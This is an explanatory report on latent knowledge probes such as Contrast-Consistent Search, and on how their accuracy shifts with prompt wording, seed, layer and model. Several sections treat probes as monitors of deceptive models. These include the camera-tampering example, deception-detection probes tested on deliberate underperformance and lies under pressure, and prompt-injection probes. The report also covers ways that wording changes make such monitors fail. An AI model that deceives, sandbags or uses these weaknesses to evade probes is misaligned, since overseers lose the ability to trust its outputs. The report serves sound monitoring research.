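# How latent knowledge probes vary with prompt wording, random seed, layer and model

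## What is a latent knowledge probe, and what could make its results vary?

A latent knowledge probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes to recover what a model has learned about the world, which can differ from the answers it gives. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-studied method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labelled examples.

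The accuracy of such a probe depends partly on choices that have little to do with the model's knowledge, such as the wording around the question, the random numbers used to start training, and the layer the probe reads. It also varies between models. An accuracy of 85%, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how much it would have changed if the researcher had chosen differently.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

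A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and the vectors of other tokens in the text. These vectors are called activations. In most current models, the last layer's output determines the prediction of the next token. GPT-J, one of the six models in the original CCS experiments, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token question produces more than a million numbers that don't appear in the answer.

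A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can read such a vector. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and puts the total z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5. The weights form a vector θ, which points in the direction along which the probe separates true from false. The probe is deliberately too simple to determine whether cats are mammals, so if it sorts true statements from false ones, it must be using something that the model has already computed.

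*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used labelled examples to train probes to classify statements as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes can fail in basic ways, for instance on negated statements. A probe can score well on its training data by detecting a feature that happens to correlate with truth in that data.

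### Why read activations instead of answers

Researchers look for knowledge inside language models because training can lead the models to output false statements. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot spot. Burns and colleagues argued that in both cases the model may still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had posed the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may well encode the tampering even though the predicted picture does not show it.

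A probe trained on labels is of limited help in that situation. Where people cannot check the answer they cannot supply the label, and where they can, the label records what people believe. This is the reason for wanting an unsupervised method. There is also a more everyday motive: as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, linear probes are cheap and leave the model unchanged, which makes them candidates for monitoring deception. It cites supervised probes that reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

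This report uses "knowledge" loosely, as shorthand for information about the world that a model's weights encode. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in the same way and leaves aside whether a model believes anything.

### How CCS works

CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to one. This property can be used without labels. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way, but Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

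The procedure begins with a template, the fixed wording placed around each question. The researcher writes each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, to make a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". Exactly one text in each pair is true, and CCS is never given labels showing which one.

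The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation vector at the last token in one chosen layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. We call the two vectors φ⁺ (for the "Yes" text) and φ⁻ (for the "No" text).

These vectors differ in two obvious ways. One text is true and the other false, which is the difference of interest, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the answer word, CCS subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" vectors in the dataset from each "Yes" vector, and the mean of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector. For example, suppose one coordinate equals 5 for every "Yes" text and −5 for every "No" text, plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. The raw values are then 6, 4, −4 and −6, and their sign depends only on the answer word.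 If each answer word has equal numbers of true and false texts, the means are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. In real activations, the subtraction only partly removes the effect of the answer word.

The probe turns each centred vector φ̃ into a probability, p = σ(θ·φ̃ + b), so every pair yields p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

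consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss (original) = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it has a useless solution, in which the probe gives 0.5 to everything, and Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule that out. Their version has a quirk. It is small when one of the probabilities is near 0 and takes no account of probabilities near 1, so it pulls the outputs downwards. A probe that had to give the same number to every text would do best at 0.4, with a total loss of 0.2. Nothing about truth calls for that lean, and Farquhar and colleagues replaced the term with a symmetric one:

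confidence loss (symmetric) = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

For the final answer CCS uses both halves of the pair. Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ each estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", it averages them:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

and answers "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, revised the account of what the confidence loss does by removing each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Mean accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone, but stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone. Preventing the constant answer of 0.5 by other means did not make up for the missing confidence loss. Their explanation is that a direction along which the activations barely vary gives probabilities near 0.5 for every text, so it satisfies the consistency loss without representing anything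 meaningful. The confidence loss pulls θ towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and contrast pairs tend to make the wanted feature one of those. This account gives less reason than the original one to think that CCS finds truth, because features unrelated to truth can also have high variance.

### One pair by hand, and the sign ambiguity

If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for a pair, the consistency loss is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01. The smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.1, so the symmetric confidence loss is also 0.01. The averaged prediction is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the answer is "Yes".

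Now reverse the sign of every weight and of the bias. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), each probability p becomes 1 − p.

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss | p̃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Flipped probe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | No |

The two probes have the same loss but give opposite answers. This sign ambiguity arises because CCS can sort questions into two groups, but its loss does not determine which group is the true one. With the original confidence loss, the totals in this example do differ, at 0.05 and 0.02, but the flipped probe's total is lower only because its probabilities add up to 0.9 rather than 1.1.

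To decide which group of statements was the true one, Burns and colleagues scored both labellings against the correct answers in their evaluations and kept the better one. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. It uses one bit of information from the labels and ensures that no probe scores below 50%. Burns and colleagues also described a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement is therefore the false one, provided that the model handles such compounds properly.

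### Simpler methods, a floor and a ceiling

Much simpler methods than CCS can also use contrast pairs. Top-component clustering (CRC-TPC) finds the direction in which the differences φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ vary most across pairs, then splits the pairs at zero along it. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the same differences into two groups around two centres. Like CCS, neither method determines the sign, which is needed to tell which group corresponds to "true".

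Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that top-component clustering reached about 97% of the accuracy of CCS, and gave a reason. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. After the means are gone,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squared terms are large when positions are extreme, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Maximizing the variance therefore does much of what the two CCS losses do, without a random starting point.

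A probe's accuracy needs both a lower and an upper reference point. The upper one is the supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations, usually by logistic regression. It shows how much of the answer a linear probe could extract with those labels. Ceilings are not always comparable across papers, because Burns and colleagues measured theirs on held-out questions, while Farquhar and colleagues reported accuracy on the training data, which tends to be higher.

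The random-probe floor comes from Roger (2023), *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which scored untrained, randomly initialised CCS probes by the usual rules. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%. Choosing the better labelling explains only a little of the gap above 50%, since coin-flip answers to 400 questions would average about 52% when scored this way. The rest comes from the activations, where truth, or something close to it, can be so prominent that a random direction often picks up part of it. In a reply below the post, the CCS team fairly pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. But a score of 78% on such a dataset, though well above 50%, is poor evidence that training achieved anything.

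### The choices behind a score

A facet is a choice in the measurement that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. The facets that matter most for these probes are the prompt template, the random seed, the layer and token, the model, the test items and the software details. Three groups that describe their method as CCS made different choices for several of these facets.

| | Burns and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Schouten and Bloem |
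|---|---|---|---|
| Main layer | Last | 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B; encoder output in two T5 models | 16 in Llama-2-7B |
| Token | Last | Last | Last (full stop) and next to last (answer) |
| Normalisation | Mean, then average vector length | Mean, then standard deviation of each dimension | Mean only |
| Confidence loss | Original | Symmetric | Symmetric |
| Random starts | 10, keeping the lowest loss | 50, reporting all | 30, reporting mean and spread |

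Templates differ in ways a reader would barely notice. For one topic-classification dataset, Burns and colleagues asked in one template which of two choices was the topic of the example, and in another which category the paragraph belonged to. They used about nine templates per dataset, while Farquhar and colleagues mostly used one.

The seed sets the probe's random initial weights. CCS training lowers the loss step by step, so different initial weights can lead to different probes. The size of this effect depends heavily on the dataset. Schouten and Bloem found an accuracy of 100% with no visible spread on a set of simple comparisons, but 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points on a set of inference questions.

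The choice of test items adds sampling error. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from most datasets and tested on 400 of them. Testing on a different 400 would typically shift an accuracy near 70% by about two points, even if nothing else changed.

Software is the easiest facet to overlook. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an undated list of faults in the first public code, reports that the linear probe lacked its sigmoid. Without it, the outputs are not probabilities and the two losses don't measure what they are meant to. It also lists the omission of variance normalisation by default, which matters a good deal under even slight regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Even correct code leaves open the model's numerical precision and the number of texts it processes in each batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied both for supervised probes on Llama, Qwen and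 Gemma models. As a control, the study retrained all 864 probes on the same stored activations with the same seed and got identical accuracies, so any differences between settings came from how the activations were computed.

### Accuracy, direction and individual answers

Most papers report accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same while other things change, including the direction θ. The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For CCS, the sign of the cosine doesn't matter, because a flipped probe is an equally good solution.

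Cosines need care in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so Roger could treat 0.4 between CCS probes from different seeds as substantial agreement. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average of 0.25 among ten supervised toxicity probes, each trained on a different 500 comments from the same dataset, and reads it as evidence of diversity. Both readings are defensible, because the plain cosine gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary and which cannot affect any answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

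cos_Σ(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂)

In that study, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well truth probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. A low plain cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes behave differently. Probes with similar accuracy can also have different directions. Roger used CCS to find 20 directions in sequence, constraining each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy declined only slightly.

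For anyone who wants to use a probe, the answers to individual questions matter most. Suppose two probes each answer ten yes-or-no questions:

| Questions | Probe A | Probe B | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 4–6 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 7–10 | Right | Right | Yes |

Both probes are 70% accurate, but they disagree on six questions out of ten, which a table of accuracies would not show. In general, two probes with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can disagree on any share of the questions from zero to 2(1 − a). If their errors were independent, the share would be 2a(1 − a), or 42% here. Two probes that are 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the questions, so high accuracy does guarantee fairly stable answers. At the roughly 71% accuracy that CCS averaged in the original experiments, the maximum is about 58%, which guarantees very little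 stability.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, define consistency as the share of items on which two models give the same answer, and correct-consistency as the share on which they give the same right answer. In the example above, both are 40%. They measured whole language models fine-tuned with different seeds, so their numbers do not carry over to probes, but they show that models can disagree on individual items even when their accuracy is similar. On the reading-comprehension dataset BoolQ, average accuracy was 85% and hardly moved between seeds, yet pairs of seeds disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On COPA, a small causal-reasoning dataset, average accuracy was 73% and pairs disagreed on 32%.

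## How much does accuracy change when the prompt is reworded?

In the original CCS experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates was about three percentage points. Other changes to the prompt have had much larger effects, and one pushed every method's accuracy far below chance on one model. Four kinds of change need to be considered separately, because a good truth probe should not respond to all of them in the same way.

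| Change | Example | What a truth probe should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is this review positive?" becomes "Did the reviewer like the film?" | Give the same answer |
| Format change | Typos or stray punctuation | Give the same answer |
| Added instruction | "Take each question literally" before the question | Give the same answer, unless the instruction changes the question |
| Reversed meaning | "Cats are mammals" becomes "Cats are not mammals" | Give the opposite answer |

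### Paraphrased templates

Burns and colleagues tested between 8 and 13 templates for each of ten datasets on six models. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, then averaged these standard deviations. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which picks the answer to which the language model assigns a higher probability. They also tried a calibrated version of zero-shot answering, which moves the threshold so that both answers come up equally often. The averages below leave out the model T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets.

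| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread across templates (points) | Spread ÷ accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 | 0.54 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 | 0.35 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 | 0.15 |
| Top-component clustering | 70.1 | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| Supervised ceiling | 83.7 | 2.4 | 0.07 |

A standard deviation of 3.2 points is still large for anyone who uses a single template. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of nine templates will beat the worst by about three standard deviations on average, which is nearly ten points for CCS and about twenty for zero-shot answers.

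Burns and colleagues concluded that CCS halves sensitivity to the prompt, and the arithmetic supports this. A method near chance has little room to vary, so a weak probe could look stable only because it performs poorly. To account for this, the last column of the table divides each spread by the accuracy above 50%. This measure is rough because it uses averages over very different datasets, but it gives CCS a larger advantage. The difference is clearest for GPT-J, where calibrated zero-shot answers were 6.0 points above chance with a spread of 5.2, while CCS was 11.7 points above chance with a spread of 2.5.

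The scoring rule may still slightly understate how much CCS accuracy varies with wording. Suppose zero-shot answers and CCS both score 45% under one template and 55% under another. The zero-shot scores stay the same, but if the evaluation picks the better labelling for CCS separately for each template, its 45% becomes 55% and the difference disappears. This matters only on datasets where the probe is close to chance.

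The more serious problem is that Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe on all of a dataset's templates together, which favoured directions that work under all the wordings. They also subtracted the mean activations separately for each template, which removed any constant shift that a particular wording caused. Zero-shot answering had neither advantage. A like-for-like test would train the probe on one template and measure the spread over the others. They came close to this in an experiment on small training sets, where they trained on one template, tested on all of them, and found that CCS often still did well. However, they chose the training template by its zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels, and gave no standard deviation across templates.

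The CCS loss also explains only part of the reduction in spread. Top-component clustering does not use that loss, yet its spread in the same setting was 4.1 points, about two thirds of the way from calibrated zero-shot to CCS. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from contrast pairs and pooled templates. When Burns and colleagues made the training data more varied by training one CCS probe on all ten datasets at once, the average spread rose slightly to 3.7 points, and on T5 it doubled from 3.0 to 6.0.

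The halving also doesn't hold for every model. On T0, accuracy varied by 2.7 points with calibrated zero-shot answers and by 3.3 points with CCS. A model trained on the tasks can evidently answer consistently without a probe.

Farquhar and colleagues found that pooling templates had no major effect on average accuracy. Using a single template was slightly less accurate than using several on BoolQ with two of their three models, and slightly more accurate on film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, a large DeepMind model. These results don't show how much pooling reduces the spread in accuracy.

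### Typos, punctuation and word order

The most thorough test of format changes used supervised probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) inserted up to five typos per statement, added stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, and rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also translated statements into French and Spanish, which is closer to paraphrasing. They trained a new probe on each altered dataset. If a probe does badly even after this retraining, the activations no longer separate true from false statements as well.

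On simple factual statements, linear and non-linear probes of Llama 3.1 8B both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as the text became less familiar to the model, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it reads. Asking the model directly whether each statement was correct was less robust than using either probe. Probe scores also fell at a similar rate on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test, so a correct answer in the usual format did not indicate that the probes would still separate true statements from false ones when the format changed.

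The size of the decline is hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues summarise it with what they describe as a standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity. But the slope reaches −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on one dataset, and a slope in a regression with one predictor cannot exceed 1 in size if both variables are standardised. The signs of the slopes are more informative. Most are negative, but those for Gemma 3 4B ran from −0.10 to +0.29 over four datasets, so this kind of brittleness may not be universal. A slope can also be flat because AUROC was low to begin with. The researchers left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered text and had little room to fall.

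Unfamiliar text may not fully explain the decline in AUROC, since translation lowered it without measurably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so some of the decline could come from information moving to a different layer.

### Text added around the question

Adding text before a question can change how a model answers it. Burns and colleagues added a prefix of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the falsehoods while its activations still encoded the truth. On UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

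Only UnifiedQA showed this result, which looks like what latent knowledge researchers are looking for. Across five models, the prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy by less than two points on average, and on GPT-J it raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.0% to 59.2%. On DeBERTa, it lowered CCS accuracy by 3.1 points and zero-shot accuracy by 0.8. Even on UnifiedQA, CCS was robust only with activations from the encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the output, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

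Burns and colleagues also doubted their own account of the prefix. When they filled it with correct answers, the models behaved similarly, which suggests that the prefix may hurt accuracy because it is odd rather than because it is false. With the false prefix, UnifiedQA's most probable words after a film review were mostly irrelevant to sentiment, and many were numbers. They took this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context, though it is weaker evidence that the model knew the right answer and said something else.

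Other researchers later tried harsher additions to the prompt, this time training CCS on clean prompts and testing it on altered ones. Two additions asked for the incorrect answer, before or after the question. The other two mentioned either the correct or the incorrect answer before the question. For each of the four models that could do the task to begin with, at least one addition lowered zero-shot accuracy below 50%. The probes usually lost accuracy too, but less than zero-shot answering did.

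The most striking result again came from UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 85% to 27% when a request for the incorrect answer was placed before the question. The accuracy of the CCS probe only went from 81% to 80%. The model's low score largely reflects it following the instruction, since its answers were scored against the original question. With this prompt, the probe and the model disagreed on 70% of questions, and the probe was right in 86% of those cases. Without the request, they disagreed on 24% of questions, and the probe was right only about half the time when they did. Disagreement therefore helped identify the correct answer when the model had a reason to give a wrong one, but hardly at all otherwise.

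DeBERTa gave the opposite result. When the prompt mentioned the incorrect answer beforehand, accuracy fell below 31% for every method, including supervised probes. Those scores are too far below 50% to be noise, so the methods were systematically giving the wrong answer, perhaps because they had started to respond to which answer the prompt mentioned.

Farquhar and colleagues tested wording that a researcher might add to a prompt in good faith. They used TruthfulQA, a dataset whose questions invite common misconceptions. The default template contains a question, a proposed answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" template begins with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" template attributes the same instructions to a Professor Smith and introduces what follows as the professor's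 responses. The professor text comes word for word from the original TruthfulQA work, where it had improved the answers that models wrote. Farquhar and colleagues made the literal version by cutting the phrases about the professor.

The unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla-70B with the default template. Both longer templates raised their accuracy, especially for k-means and top-component clustering, and true and false answers formed somewhat clearer groups in the activations. The pattern was weaker on the other models. On T5-11B, most results were at chance whatever the template. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of that model trained to follow instructions, the differences were less systematic, although k-means clearly did best with the professor template. The paper's main text and appendix print slightly different versions of the default template.

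Farquhar and colleagues argued that this result undermines the case for CCS, which was that its loss captures something special about truth. The template affects the classifier's accuracy, but the loss gives no basis for choosing one. Picking the most accurate template would require labels, which CCS was supposed to do without. They also argued that if the probe were detecting the model's knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference.

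The last step is open to challenge because a warning about myths may change what the model works out as it reads, as well as how easily a probe can detect the result. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS can succeed only if the model actively evaluates whether the input is true, and the default template may not prompt Chinchilla-70B to do so. Supervised probes could help decide between these accounts. If their accuracy on new questions also rose with the professor template, the template must have added usable information, whereas if it stayed flat, the information was already there and the template only made it more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, which favours the second account. But they measured its accuracy on its own training data, which a classifier with thousands of weights can fit well even if the activations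 contain little information about the answers.

Either way, nobody without labels can tell which of the three templates to trust. Adding a random word or a character's opinion to the prompt can also lead an unsupervised probe to learn that feature instead of the truth, which is worse than a drop in accuracy.

Supervised probes are also sensitive to instructions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. They asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer multiple-choice questions directly, with a one-sentence explanation, or with long reasoning. Asking for reasoning did not make the answers less accurate, but it changed how well the probes told right answers from wrong ones. The probes generally did worst with one-sentence explanations. They did better with long reasoning, though only occasionally as well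 as with direct answers.

Srey and colleagues hypothesize that a one-sentence explanation adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while a longer one has more relevant content. One exception was a set of mathematics problems, where reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the model also writes different text in each condition and the probe reads activations from that text. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as the default.

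### Instructions that create the training data

Some probes are meant to detect an intention to deceive rather than whether a statement is true, and their labels come from the instruction in the prompt. The researcher shows the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trains a probe to tell the two apart. These instructions vary widely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) lists two such probes with nearly identical designs, one with "untruthful" in its instructions and the other with "dishonest", and another probe that uses simple role-play scenarios instead.

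In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair mattered far more than the layer or the training facts. They wrote 23 pairs about specific behaviours, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and 34 that only framed honesty and dishonesty in different ways. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses.

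| Test data | AUROC, default pair | AUROC, best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the prompt openly requests | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| False statements under pressure, on facts the model knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The 0.374 means the default probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The right-hand column overstates performance because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose one pair in advance, using a small validation set, the average fell to 0.721. Still, the gain is not all luck. When they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance among 16 candidates.

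Their explanation is that different instructions teach the probe to detect different kinds of deceptive intent. If so, much of this variation comes from changes in the meaning of the instructions, not just their wording. The overall result does not separate the effect of naming a different kind of deception from the effect of phrasing the same contrast differently. Further evidence only partly supports the explanation. On synthetic data for 16 kinds of deception, the probe built for a given kind ranked among the top three in only eight cases.

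### Statements with the meaning reversed

The tests so far mostly check whether a probe keeps its answer. A probe that ignored the statement would always keep its answer, so tests should also check that the answer changes when it should. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) did this for CCS on 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired "safe" statements with "harmful" ones, such as stereotypes about women or minorities. In some pairs, one statement is the other with "not" inserted. In others, the two statements express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead".

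Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", so a pair yields four probabilities. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The first metric, Polar Consistency, measures departures from this:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

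The two signs make the result negative if the probe prefers one statement when the answer is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". The second metric, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Values near zero are best for both metrics. The first and last rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the middle two show why neither metric is enough alone.

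| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Hesitant but consistent | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Uninformative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

An uninformative probe scores perfectly on Polar Consistency, and its Contradiction Index is close to that of a probe that is consistent but has low confidence. The median Contradiction Index was 0.41 across the layers of the larger models where the probe separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time. That value could reflect low confidence, real contradictions or both.

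In their main test, Sadiekh and colleagues compared three datasets: one made only with "not", one that mixed negations with freely worded opposites, and a control that replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On models with at least two billion parameters, the first two datasets gave similar results, with mean differences of 0.030 in Polar Consistency and 0.073 in the Contradiction Index. Replacing "not" with "ttt" produced differences of 0.274 and 0.322. The probes therefore respond to "not" itself, not just to the presence of an extra word.

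The small differences are weaker evidence of robustness to paraphrase. They are differences between averages over two datasets with different statements, and these averages can agree even if rewording would change many individual answers. The analysis also left out layers where accuracy was below 62.5%. That filter is sensible, because a probe that accepted every statement without "not" and rejected every statement with it would score well on both metrics. Its accuracy would be only about 53%, since "not" appears in roughly half of the true statements and half of the false ones. But the filter removed nearly half the layers of the larger models and about four fifths of those in the smaller ones, so the results show stability only in layers where CCS already worked.

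A supervised probe can fail on negated statements either because the model's activations don't separate true from false or because the probe was trained on a different wording. The probes that failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests had been trained on the statements before negation. When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, these did as well as the probes for the originals. The activations therefore still separated true from false, but a probe trained on one wording did not necessarily work on the other. Someone who monitors a model with a fixed probe can't retrain it for each new phrasing, so the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found is the one that matters in practice.

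## Can a probe be trained to ignore wording?

Training on varied wording can make a probe more robust, but methods that penalise it for scoring paraphrases differently have so far added little. Without any remedy, a probe can fail badly on paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in five language models, found with TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on that wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Swapping individual words lowered AUROC about as much as translating a question into another language and back, so the direction may have depended on something specific to the original text.

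### Training on several templates

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on all of a dataset's templates together and subtract a separate mean for each template, as Burns and colleagues did by default. The subtraction doesn't help if a template changes the direction that separates true from false. The probe then has to find a direction that works tolerably well under all the templates.

Another drawback of subtracting a separate mean for each template is that calculating each mean requires a batch of texts in that template. A monitor given a single question in a new wording therefore has no mean to subtract.

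Farquhar and colleagues found that pooling prompt templates did little to improve average accuracy and did not reliably make the probes more consistent. On film reviews with Chinchilla-70B, accuracy varied less between seeds with a single template than with several.

Training on varied templates helped more clearly in a related task, detecting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe of Qwen3-8B trained on one attack template caught 55% of plain-text attacks in applications absent from its training data, while a probe trained on several templates caught 81%. In applications that were in the training data, the figures were 94% and 96%, so testing only on those would have missed most of the benefit.

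### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

Adding paraphrases to the training data exposes a classifier to more wordings but doesn't require it to treat them alike. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) draws this distinction for classifiers that check claims against documents. In 2024, Belrose, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a successor to CCS that trains latent knowledge probes to treat paraphrases alike. They called it VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

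VINC-S needs several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. A text's score is θ·φ, where φ is its activation vector and θ is a unit vector. A statement has score u⁺ and its negation has score u⁻, and ū⁺ and ū⁻ are the averages of these scores over the paraphrases. VINC-S chooses the θ that maximises a weighted sum of four terms.

To see what the terms do, suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that every statement appears in two wordings, A and B, and that half the statements are true. True statements have the activation (3, 1) under A and (−3, 1) under B. False statements have (−3, −1) under A and (3, −1) under B. The first coordinate is larger in magnitude, but its relation to truth reverses with the wording, while the second is positive for true statements and negative for false ones under both wordings.

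| Term | Definition | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Var(ū⁺) + Var(ū⁻) | 0 | 2 |
| Invariance | −(average variance of u⁺ among paraphrases + the same for u⁻) | −18 | 0 |
| Negation consistency | −2 Cov(ū⁺, ū⁻) | 0 | 2 |
| Supervision (optional) | Variance between the mean score of true texts and that of false texts | 0 | 1 |

Both templates already have a mean of zero, so normalising them separately changes nothing here. Top-component clustering on the pooled data would select the first coordinate, because it varies most, and would get every answer right under one wording and all of them wrong under the other. With all four weights set to 1, VINC-S gives the first coordinate a score of −18 and the second a score of 5, so it selects the second.

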